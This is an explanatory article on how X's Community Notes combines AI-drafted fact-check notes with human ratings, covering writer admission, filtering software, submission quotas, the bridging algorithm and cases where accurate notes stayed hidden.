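# Human Approval of AI-Written Fact-Checks and Annotations

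## How AI came to draft fact-checks that people approve

In human approval of AI-written fact-checks, a language model researches a claim and drafts a correction or added context, and people decide whether the public sees it. The largest working example is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes on posts they think are misleading, each with a link to a source, and rate one another's notes. An algorithm uses those ratings to determine which notes everyone sees. Since September 2025, automated accounts, called AI writers, have also been able to propose notes, but they cannot rate them. A year later, they were producing more than half of the notes on display.

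### One post, from request to silence

In October 2025 a video clip from the American news channel MSNBC circulated on X, showing large crowds in Boston at the No Kings protests, a wave of demonstrations against President Trump. Users who doubt a post can request a note on it, and X passes posts with enough requests to AI writers. According to BOOM's *AI Joins X's Community Notes, With Human Oversight*, AI notes were at first to appear only on posts where users had asked for context, so somebody had very probably asked about this one. An AI writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and the BBC both placed the footage at the October protest.

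Like every proposed note, the draft went first to the contributors. They never approved it, so X never displayed it to the public. But contributors can see and screenshot drafts, and screenshots of this one spread, as the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that has since disappeared, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer's account later issued a correction. The system had worked by its own rule, since the false note never appeared under the clip, but it is hard to call the episode a success when the draft misled people anyway.

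In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer Nathan Young described how his software produced the first AI-written note to reach the public. X sent his program a post that had drawn enough requests for a note. The program passed the post to Perplexity, a language model that searches the web and returns a summary with citations. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a note of under 280 characters, checked that the linked page supported it, and applied filters, including one for posts that were merely sarcastic. The note then went to X for human contributors to vote on. Over three weeks, Young's notes drew more than 700,000 views.

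The finished notes are short. Young's instructions to the model include an example of a good note about the rumours of Trump's death in the summer of 2025. It is one line, with a link, stating that Trump had been out golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters. The example of a bad note is a longer version that calls the rumours false.

### Shown, rejected, undecided

Contributors rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the bridging algorithm uses those ratings to give the note one of three statuses. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), engineers on the Community Notes team, defines these statuses. A note has the status "Needs More Ratings" while contributors have reached no consensus on it, and only contributors can see it during that time, as Mohammadi et al. (2026) illustrate.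 "Currently Rated Helpful" means that people who usually disagree with each other have found the note helpful, which is the agreement the algorithm is designed to detect. X then shows the note to everyone, alongside the post. "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means that the consensus went against the note, and X rejects it.

The word "currently" is literal, because a note can lose its helpful status. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which was rated helpful about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account that had posted the story then asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note was back to needing more ratings.

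DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that 88% of all notes never leave undecided status, a share that has barely changed in three years. Some of those notes belong there, but others plainly do not. In June 2026 a false rumour spread that a late update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary included no votes for the candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X displayed none of the roughly fifty notes written to correct the rumour because the raters could not agree. To an ordinary reader, the outcome looks the same as in the MSNBC case. A post without a note may be accurate, may have drawn no notes, or may have drawn fifty that failed to persuade enough raters.

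### Why drafting and deciding came apart

Young points out that any fact-checking system has to settle who writes the checks and who decides whether to display them. On social media, outside fact-checking organisations usually wrote the checks and the platform's moderators decided whether to display them. According to *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), that work was often slow and limited in scale, and large parts of the public did not trust it.

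Community Notes gave both jobs to users, mainly to address the problem of trust. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) draws on several election cycles of studying rumours to argue that a crowd's correction can have a legitimacy among people who distrust institutions that a professional's lacks.

It did less for speed and scale. On Community Notes, an unpaid volunteer still has to find the claim in a post, search for evidence, reconcile conflicting sources and compress the result into a few neutral sentences. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this effort limits the number of notes and delays them. Rating a note properly also takes work, but much less. A single writer, human or machine, can produce a good draft, but rating needs many different people because the note has to win agreement from people who normally disagree.

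Li and colleagues built their June 2025 proposal on this difference. People and language models would submit notes to a single pool under the same rules, and only people would rate them. Their central claim is that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates a note rather than who drafts it, so a platform can automate the drafting without losing that trust. They also expected models to learn to write better notes from the ratings, through a method they named reinforcement learning from community feedback. They warned that models might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, human writers might lose the motivation to take part, notes might converge on one bland and inoffensive style, and the volume of drafts might overwhelm the raters.

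The claim about trust was a premise of the proposal, not a finding. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. Until the proposal, contributors had both written and rated the notes, so any trust in the programme could have come from the writing or the rating. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a 2026 article based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, found that they regarded both community notes and AI writers as useful complements to professional work, not as replacements for it.

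### From pilot to majority

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. For more than four years, X had no official route for AI-written notes, though some note-writing was automated. CJR found one account, outside the later AI scheme, that had produced over fifty thousand notes in a year, all warning of deceptive websites.

X announced the AI writer pilot on 1 July 2025. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported that anyone could build a writer, but that its notes would appear only if people with different perspectives found them helpful. The company said humans were "still in charge". It expected to admit the first group of writers by the end of July, according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. The first AI writer joined on 2 September 2025, according to Miller and colleagues.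 Accounts that place the start in July use the date of the announcement.

AI note-writing grew modestly at first. In early November CJR counted eight AI accounts that together wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes that became visible each day. Later that month Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had written the mistaken MSNBC note, had become the most prolific contributor. It had submitted 1,143 notes since the start of September, and 174 of them had been rated helpful. The leading human had submitted 443, of which 105 had been rated helpful.

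On 5 February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which AI and people write together. A contributor with a good enough record requests a note, and Grok, X's chatbot, drafts it. Other contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X's explanation that "the system" reviews the suggestions and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement.

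AI writers' share of visible notes passed half in May 2026. Just eight of them wrote 50.3% of these notes in the first three weeks of that month, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. A running tally, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of almost 59% on 5 May, but it includes collaborative notes in the AI share. The choice of definition changes the figure by some points, but AI's share exceeds half in both counts.

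The latest figures are higher and cover only the Community Writer, an AI writer that the platform's own team built and runs. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 52% of shown notes in June. According to DiResta, its six accounts produced 55% in September and submitted more than 90% of all notes from AI writers. The 55% does not include shown notes from other AI writers.

The daily number of shown notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026, and Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. DiResta's figure makes the growth look less purely additive. If the Community Writer supplies 55% of the new total, everyone else supplies 0.45 × 1.86, or about 84% of the volume that existed before the first AI writer arrived. Human writers are only part of "everyone else", so they must be getting fewer notes shown than they used to. The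 two figures cover slightly different weeks, and volunteers may have left for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other platforms have adopted the same basic design. Meta publishes notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, where it has ended its third-party fact-checking programme, and is testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, according to its *Community Notes* page. TikTok opened its version, Footnotes, to American users in July 2025 with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors (Presser, 2025). YouTube may publish a viewer's note if many people across a broad set of perspectives rate it helpful, according to its *Write notes on videos* page. Outsiders can study X's system far more closely than these because X releases its notes, ratings and algorithm. Meta publishes about 240 notes a day, but *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact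 checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that its public data amounts to a dashboard linking to about forty recent ones. Most of what is known about crowds approving AI drafts therefore comes from X.

### Who decides on an AI draft

Community Notes is only one of the ways that AI drafts get published. A crowd decides whether each note is displayed, and no individual can publish a note or be held responsible for it. In a newsroom that uses a language model for its copy, one editor can accept, rewrite or refuse the draft. The editor bears editorial responsibility, meaning that a named person or organisation is legally or professionally answerable for what appears. In the replies under posts on X, anyone can write "@grok is this true?" and Grok answers in the thread without anyone approving the answer first.

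Some AI-written notes need approval from both an editor and a crowd of raters. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 midterm elections, and she approves each draft before it goes to the raters because the software is "sometimes a bit janky". In Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, a project from the journalism institute Poynter, automated checks replace the editor's approval, and the AI writer usually proposes no note.

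Miller and colleagues explain that when a user asks Grok "is this true?" about a post, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note and uses it in choosing which posts to offer to AI writers. One question can therefore lead to both an unreviewed reply from Grok and a slower process in which an AI writer drafts a note and contributors rate it.

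## What software decides before a person sees a draft

Only contributors' ratings can put a note under a post on X. But before contributors can rate an AI-written note, programs have admitted its writer, picked the post, written several versions of the text and discarded most of them. Miller and colleagues describe each of these steps, and their team has released the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can check much of the account. Their measurements cover 2 to 29 June 2026, when they paused all updates to measure a stable system.

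### Admission

To run an AI writer, a developer needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and does not already belong to a contributor. The writer then uses an interface to fetch candidate posts, get drafts scored, submit and delete notes, and look up a note's status and ratings. X's developer documentation presents scoring as a check to run before submitting, so X's software can score a draft that no contributor will see.

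A new writer starts in a test mode, where contributors cannot rate its notes. To leave it, the writer must pass three automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past notes and their ratings. It predicts whether contributors will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion.

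X sets the ClaimOpinion standard by comparing a new writer's notes with notes that contributors have approved. At least 30% of the writer's notes must score above the bottom fifth of shown notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth. This is fairly lenient, since a writer could pass with 35 of its 50 notes in the bottom fifth, as long as no more than 15 of them were in the bottom twentieth. None of the three checks tests whether a note is true.

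Software decides which writers to admit, but it has rejected few. Of the 65 accounts that began the test period, five failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. The other 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

### Which posts a writer receives

An AI writer can write notes only on posts that X puts into four feeds, while a human contributor can write one on any post. The feeds differ in how strongly users have signalled that a post may be misleading. Access to the bigger feeds depends on the AI writer's hit rate, which is the number of its notes that were shown minus the number that were rejected, all divided by the number it submitted.

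| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts a day | What a writer needs for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note, with the strongest demand | 428 | Admission |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of notes rejected |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | The same as for Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | 24,389 | The same, plus at least 100 more shown than rejected notes in the past 90 days |

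The request button is older than the AI writers. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it originally alerted the most successful human writers once enough people had asked for a note on a post. Those writers could then choose to propose one. The AI feeds extend this system to software. A post usually enters the XXL feed first and later moves into smaller feeds as more people express doubt. In June, the median post in the Small feed was about ten hours old, compared with three hours in the XXL feed, where one post in ten arrived within nine minutes of publication.

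Users request notes on posts they doubt, and X's rule determines how many requests make a post eligible for an AI-written note. The rule gives more weight to users whose earlier requests led to good notes. X can also limit how many eligible posts it sends to a program. In 2025, when the scheme was new, Young reported that his program was receiving only a very small fraction of them.

### Picking, drafting and rejecting

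The Community Writer runs most of these posts through its Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates whether a note on a post would be shown. Its builders trained it on posts from the same feeds, labelled by whether any writer's note on them had won approval. The inputs include the post's text, language and age, its likes, replies and views, the author's following, and how earlier notes on the same author had fared. A post that few people have seen scores badly whatever its content, because a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it. The Community Writer switches the model off for the Small feed, where demand for notes is strongest, so no program filters those posts at this stage.

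Two language models then research each remaining post and draft notes. One is Grok 4.20, a general model that works from long instructions. The other, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data and needs only a short prompt, which includes the links that users most often suggested when they requested a note. Both can search the web and X and look at images and video. Either can skip a post if it finds that the post needs no context or that the evidence is too thin. Each model produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion, which also helped to admit the writer, picks the best one from each model.

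The surviving drafts go to the rejectors, four automatic filters that can stop a note before submission:

- The Helpfulness Rejector is another specially trained version of Grok. It can research the post for itself, and it predicts whether contributors would approve the note. The Community Writer samples it five times per draft and sets a lower bar where users have shown more demand.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's own record: its last 100 approved notes, and the last 100 that contributors rejected or that it deleted because of their ratings. It blocks drafts that repeat a specific earlier mistake.
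- The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with pictures or video. It compares images of the post with images of the linked pages. If a note says that a clip is old, the linked page must contain the same clip, a rule aimed at just the kind of error in the MSNBC note. A draft that fails gets three more attempts and has to pass all of them.
- The Revision Rejector deals only with second attempts. One hour and three hours after submitting a note that contributors have still not approved, the Community Writer tries again, and this filter blocks the new version unless it differs enough from the old one. Revised drafts on 35,993 posts led to only 1,363 submissions.

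When drafts from both models pass, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the other model's draft.

Other AI writers use simpler versions of this sequence. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own writer for three months. A language model rejected 29.0% of the posts it received as unlikely to seem misleading to people, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. In Mahadevan's project, a cheap model first discards everything outside American politics, a limit he chose. DiResta personally approves each draft, whereas the Community Writer has only filters at that point.

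Collaborative notes begin with a person's request, but software filters their drafts too. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), it rejects drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or score low on a language model's estimate of their accuracy. The software can retry up to ten times, and contributors do not see the rejected drafts.

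### The largest feed in June 2026

Miller and colleagues' figures for the XXL feed make it possible to follow posts through the Community Writer from one end to the other.

| Step | Posts left | Share that passed | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post enters the feed | 682,889 | | Users' questions and requests, under X's rule |
| The Notable Post Model keeps it | 116,649 | 17.1% | A program |
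| A writing model drafts a note | 76,787 | 65.9% | A program |
| A draft passes the rejectors and goes to contributors | 8,981 | 11.7% | Programs |
| X shows the note | 946 | 10.5% | Contributors' ratings, under the bridging algorithm |

About one post in 720 ended up with a shown note by this route. Software stopped 673,908 of the other 681,943, or almost 99%, before a contributor could rate anything. That figure overstates the software's influence, because many of those posts surely needed no note. People often ask Grok whether something is true when it is. A post that fails here can also return through a smaller feed as requests accumulate, or get a note from somebody else.

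The last row of the table shows that the raters let through about one submission in ten, which makes them as strict as any of the programs. The arrangement may have other faults, but the raters do not simply approve whatever they are given.

One of the programs' decisions can be compared with what people later did. The XXL feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note won approval. The posts that remained after the Notable Post Model filtered the feed contained 55.8%. The model therefore discarded nearly a quarter of the posts in the feed on which contributors approved a note. This is a good result given that it discarded 83% of all posts, and human writers did cover the posts in question. Still, in June the model discarded several hundred posts that contributors thought deserved a correction.

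After that, the rejectors remove the most drafts. By DiResta's count, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June across all feeds and queues, and contributors approved about 3,600. The Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 40,000 posts, so the software held back about five out of six drafts.

### Deletion after three ratings

The software continues to intervene after people start rating. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer fetches the latest ratings of its notes and feeds them to its Deletion Model, which predicts whether each note will ever be shown. The model is a logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It uses counts of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, and of the reasons raters ticked, such as poor sources or missing key points. These are counted separately for three groups of raters with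 different viewpoints. When the predicted chance that a note will be shown is low enough, the Community Writer withdraws it.

The model can trigger a note's deletion after five ratings, or after three or four if its confidence is high. Three people can thus unknowingly end a note's chances well before it gets the ten or so ratings needed for approval. People supply the evidence, but a program determines that three ratings are enough and predicts the rest. The purpose is to save contributors from spending time on notes with little chance of approval. Any writer, human or AI, may delete its own notes, but software can do it faster. To see ratings in real time, an AI writer must have 100 more notes shown than rejected, the same requirement as for the XXL feed, so a new AI writer cannot run this kind of deletion model.

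### The daily quota

X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. A writer with fewer than 20 notes to its name gets 10 a day. After that, the limit depends on its hit rate, *h*:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 300 × *h* |
| 5% to 10% | 15 + 700 × (*h* − 0.05) |
| 10% to 15% | 50 + 3,000 × (*h* − 0.10) |
| 15% to 20% | 200 + 6,000 × (*h* − 0.15) |
| 20% or more | 500 |

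A hit rate of 10% therefore allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Each percentage point adds more notes at higher hit rates, so going from 6% to 7% adds seven notes a day, while going from 16% to 17% adds 60. Below 5%, X uses the hit rate over the last 20 notes if that is higher. Under the same formula, the average human writer's results would earn the minimum of five notes a day.

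A rejected note lowers a writer's hit rate more than an undecided one. Suppose that 15 of a writer's last 100 notes are shown, 5 are rejected and 80 are undecided. Its hit rate is (15 − 5) ÷ 100, or 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. If it had deleted the five bad notes before contributors rejected them, they would still count among the 100 but would not be subtracted, so the rate would be 15% and the limit 200 notes a day. Prompt deletion also saves raters' time.

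A writer also may not exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days. One that has averaged 12 notes a day can submit at most 60, even with a hit rate of 20%. If it submits all 60, its average rises to 13.6 and the next day's limit to 68, so reaching 500 takes a while. The limit drops immediately to five notes a day if contributors rejected at least three of the writer's last five notes on which they reached a verdict, and to two a day if they rejected at least eight of the last ten.

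X uses the higher of two hit rates. One covers the last 100 notes, and the other covers the last 14 days but leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers are not penalized for covering posts that few people see. This exclusion probably matters a great deal. About 9% of the Community Writer's notes are shown, and a 9% hit rate allows 43 notes a day. But in June the Community Writer, which is under the same quota, submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day through six accounts, or nearly 240 per account. The formula allows that many only at a hit rate of around 16%.

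Contributors have more influence here than at any earlier stage, because their verdicts raise and lower the limit on how much a writer can submit, and they do so every day. But each writer has a single limit for all subjects, even if contributors like its work on one subject and dislike it on another.

### Who sets the menu

X's assurance that humans were "still in charge" is accurate about their veto, which they used to stop the MSNBC draft that Columbia Journalism Review reported on. But people can veto only what somebody else has proposed, and political economists have long known that proposing is also a form of power.

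The classic treatment is *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). It considers an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it in a referendum. This official, called the agenda setter, makes one proposal. If voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, which may be last year's budget or no budget at all. Voters accept any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback, even if most of them would prefer a smaller budget, because nothing smaller is on the ballot. So the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept, which is larger when the fallback is worse. In the paper's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters approve a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is in worse shape.

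Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, school districts in the state often faced zero or very low spending if voters refused a levy. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed them at least the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this guarantee sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they refused.

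The model applies to notes with a little adjustment. A note's bluntness runs from 0 (no note) to 10 (a flat statement that the post is false). Two groups of raters must both approve a note. The first group's ideal is 6 and the second's is 3, and each judges a note by its distance from that ideal. If the fallback is no note, the second group is 3 points from its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 6. The first group will accept a 6 too, so a writer that likes blunt notes can propose a 6 and get it. If the fallback is instead a mild note at 2, the second group is only 1 point from its ideal and will accept nothing above 4. If the post is so harmful that the second group's ideal rises to 5, and the fallback is again no note, it will accept a 10.

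This probably doesn't describe the Community Writer's wording very well. Romer and Rosenthal's official wants a big budget, whereas the Community Writer's builders tuned it to get notes shown, which gives little reward for wording that people would barely tolerate. Contributors also don't face a strict choice between one note and none. On the form, they rate whether a note is helpful, and they can mark a mediocre one "not helpful" without worrying about what happens if it is rejected.

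The software's power to submit nothing is harder to dismiss. If nobody else submits anything either, the result is 0 on the scale and the raters never get to vote. Romer and Rosenthal's setter can also make no proposal, and does so whenever no proposal that could win would improve on the status quo for the setter. Most cases in the XXL feed in June ended with no submission. Indicator found that AI writers were publishing in languages and on topics that reflected their algorithmic setup, as one would expect if the choice of subjects lies mainly with the software and the people who configure it.

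Users determine what enters the feeds, which consist of posts they asked about, but the software selects which of those posts to submit notes on. The Community Writer submitted notes on only 1.3% of the posts in the XXL feed. Contributors do not want a note on everything, however. When raters found fault with Li and Bakker's notes, they marked 36.6% as "not needed", against 25.7% for human notes on the same posts, often because the software had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. Stricter selection is partly a response to these complaints.

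The argument from competition is a stronger reply. Romer and Rosenthal's official has a monopoly on proposals, and their paper ends by asking whether competition between setters would give the typical voter what he or she wants or leave the setter with some power. Community Notes has no such monopoly, because anyone who dislikes an AI note, or the absence of one, can write another. People do write them, and 30% of posts with a shown note in June had no AI proposal. But 42% had no human proposal, so raters of those posts could choose only between AI drafts and nothing. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write their own. That may well be true of many of the posts, but the figures can't distinguish it from two equally possible explanations: no human writer was interested in the post, or some would have preferred a different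 note but not enough to spend half an hour on it.

There is less competition among the AI writers. Rivals to the Community Writer are always allowed to submit notes, but their notes may arrive late. When the Community Writer and another AI writer both cover a post, the Community Writer's note comes first at least nine times in ten, and Li and Bakker point out that earlier notes get more exposure and more ratings. Rivals have to build up a record before they can use the faster feeds. According to DiResta, they also have to pay for things the platform's own team gets for free, including Grok and wide access to posts on X, which are among the most cited sources in notes. Her own AI writer often cannot open state and local government websites, because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information.

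Miller and colleagues rely most on a third argument, that the community guides the software through its past ratings. ClaimOpinion, the Notable Post Model, CN Grok, the Helpfulness Rejector and the Deletion Model were all trained on what contributors had approved or rejected. If the predictions are good, the programs mostly remove notes that would have failed anyway, and raters see roughly what they would have chosen themselves. The argument is weaker where the training labels omit why a post has no shown note. The Notable Post Model's data records only whether a post received one. A false rumour on which fifty notes failed because raters could not agree, as happened with the Los Angeles mayoral vote, gets the same label as an accurate post that needed no note. A model trained on those labels is likely to pass over similar rumours, so raters would not get to judge notes on them.

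## How human ratings decide whether a note is shown

Once a draft has passed all this software, contributors rate it, and X uses their ratings to decide whether to show it. The pilot version of Community Notes picked the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, regardless of who gave them. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), this left the outcome open to partisan rating, because contributors tended to find notes by people on their own side helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues built the replacement, the bridging algorithm, at Twitter and described it in *Birdwatch* (2022). It is still the core of the system.

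### What the model estimates

The algorithm works on a huge table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. In the 2022 version, a helpful rating goes in as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Nearly every cell is empty, because nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. A technique called matrix factorization then searches for a much smaller set of numbers that reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. For a rater *u* and a note *n*, the formula is:

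predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

- μ (mu) is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater. Some people approve of almost everything.
- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. Each is a single number, positive or negative. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ, it lowers it.
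- iₙ belongs to the note alone. It is the approval that the other terms leave unexplained.

The model infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It therefore assigns similar viewpoints to two people who have usually liked and disliked the same notes.

A note can collect helpful ratings because the people who saw it were lenient raters or because it matched their views. In the model, iᵤ accounts for leniency and fᵤ · fₙ accounts for the match in views. X uses iₙ as the helpfulness score because it measures how well the note did beyond both effects. A shopping or film site would use the same mathematics but focus on fᵤ · fₙ, which predicts what each customer will like. Community Notes leaves that term out of its score because it needs one score for everybody.

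Fitting the model sets all these numbers to minimize its squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 on μ, iᵤ and iₙ but only 0.03 on the two viewpoint numbers, so the fit explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before raising a note's own score, iₙ. Wojcik and colleagues chose this design because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the platform than about showing every good one, since a bad note could damage the community and the company's reputation.

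Under their thresholds, a note with a score of at least 0.40 is shown, one at −0.08 or below is rejected, and anything in between stays undecided.

### A toy version with two camps

As a simplified example, suppose that raters belong to two equal camps, with a viewpoint of +1 in camp A and −1 in camp B, and that μ and iᵤ always sum to 0.5. The real model has no fixed camps and estimates everything at once. In the example, with the penalties switched off, a note's score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus 0.5, and its slant is half the gap between those rates.

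| Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Slant (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.45 | Shown |
| 100% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.40 | Shown, just |
| 100% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 | Undecided |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | Undecided |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | −0.10 | Rejected |

The note in the third row stays hidden even though 80% of all raters approve of it. The formula reproduces its ratings exactly: 0.5 + 0.30 + 0.20 gives 100% for camp A, and 0.5 + 0.30 − 0.20 gives 60% for camp B. Even when everyone in one camp approves of a note, at least 80% of the other camp must also approve for it to be shown.

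With equal turnout, the toy rule amounts to requiring 90% approval, and an ordinary vote with a high bar would give the same result. The two methods give different results when turnout is lopsided. If 90 people from camp A and 10 from camp B rate the note in the fourth row, which A loves and B hates, 90% of the ratings are helpful. Wojcik and colleagues give the pilot's bar as 84%, so the old rule would have shown this note to everyone, even though its bridging score is still 0.

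If nobody from camp B rates the note, the ratings alone cannot show whether it is good or partisan, so the model's penalties determine its score. Camp A's unanimous approval leaves 0.5 to explain, which can be attributed to the note's quality, its slant, or a mix of both. The penalty for attributing it to quality is five times as large, so the total penalty is lowest when quality accounts for one-sixth of the 0.5, a score of about 0.08. The note stays undecided until somebody from camp B also approves of it.

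### Small numbers, slanted notes and discarded raters

The same penalties pull down the scores of notes with few ratings, so a few early approvals can't publish a note, even if they come from both camps. The effect is as if a few imaginary raters had given every note an average rating of 0.5. For example, if there were two imaginary raters and six real ones, three from each camp, who all approved, the note would score (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 − 0.5, or 0.375, and stay hidden. With ten real raters who all approved, it would score 0.42 and X would show it.

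X's published code also contains a filter for polarised notes, which keeps a note undecided if its slant is too far from zero, whatever its score. The filter would change nothing in the toy model, because a score of 0.40 already limits the gap between the camps to 20 points. Real raters are spread unevenly along a line, so a note can have both a high score and a strong slant.

In the 2022 design, the model runs twice so that it can filter out some raters. After the first run, it compares each person's early ratings with the provisional verdicts and drops anyone who matched fewer than 66% of them. It uses early ratings because people who rate later might copy the known result. It also drops people whose own notes have mostly done badly. The second run uses only the remaining raters' ratings to decide which notes are shown. In the pilot data, these filters removed roughly half of the raters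 and half of the ratings.

X now runs several variants of the model. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) reran the published code in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, using data that now extend to June 2026. The original model and three major variants decided the status of 89.4% of the notes in their sample. No note with a final score below 0.40 remained on display, and X showed 9.4% of notes overall. Many of the undecided notes never received enough ratings, but others remained undecided despite receiving plenty.

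### Accurate notes that stay hidden

The claim behind the Los Angeles rumour of June 2026 was very easy to check. An Associated Press spokesman told PolitiFact that the AP's automated feed picked up new votes for a group of candidates including Karen Bass and Nithya Raman exactly one minute before it picked up those for the group including Spencer Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates. Over both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521). The US attorney in Los Angeles, who served in Trump's Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

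DiResta found 60 notes on the rumour in X's public data, on 29 posts that together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one corrected the rumour, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight argued that the rumour was true. X showed none of the 60, although they had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a dashboard at Toronto Metropolitan University that separates notes lacking ratings from notes on which raters are deadlocked, classed nearly all of them as deadlocked.

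DiResta concludes that a faction that strongly wants to believe a rumour can veto its correction. In the toy model, a note that camp A approves unanimously still fails once slightly more than a fifth of camp B objects. Her data covered the notes and their status but not the individual ratings, so the partisan split is an inference. But it is hard to think of a more likely reason why about fifty accurate, sourced and well-rated notes all got stuck. The veto worked in both directions, since the notes that defended the rumour also failed.

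In October 2026, a rumour spread that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was in a mental hospital. Gore (2026), in *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor*, reported that the Ohio centre in question had denied ever having him as a patient. Talarico said he had been at home in Texas with the flu. DiResta's AI writer submitted a note on the claim, and she discusses it alongside the Los Angeles case as part of the problem of getting people to agree on the facts. She complains more broadly that writers have no assurance that raters will publish a correction, even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. AI writers offer better drafting, but that does not remove this obstacle.

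It is harder to establish how often this happens. In October 2026 NewsGuard found that 93.1% of false claims on X about the midterm elections carried no note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). It found notes on 13 posts. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, the sample held about 188 posts, but EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP reported the percentage without detailing the calculation. The figure also combines posts on which nobody proposed a note, posts whose notes drew too few ratings and posts whose raters disagreed, and the bridging rule is responsible only for the last group. In an earlier sample, from the American election day in 2024, Indicator found a shown note on 29% of the posts that contained something to check, a better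 but still poor result.

Research on the whole programme is consistent with the election cases. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) analysed a year of X's public data for the think tank ISD and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit what it can do about high-stakes or polarising content. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite two further studies from 2026. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that the system underdelivers specifically on polarising topics, and Andreou and Sirivianos find a similar weakness on topics that divide people along more than one dimension.

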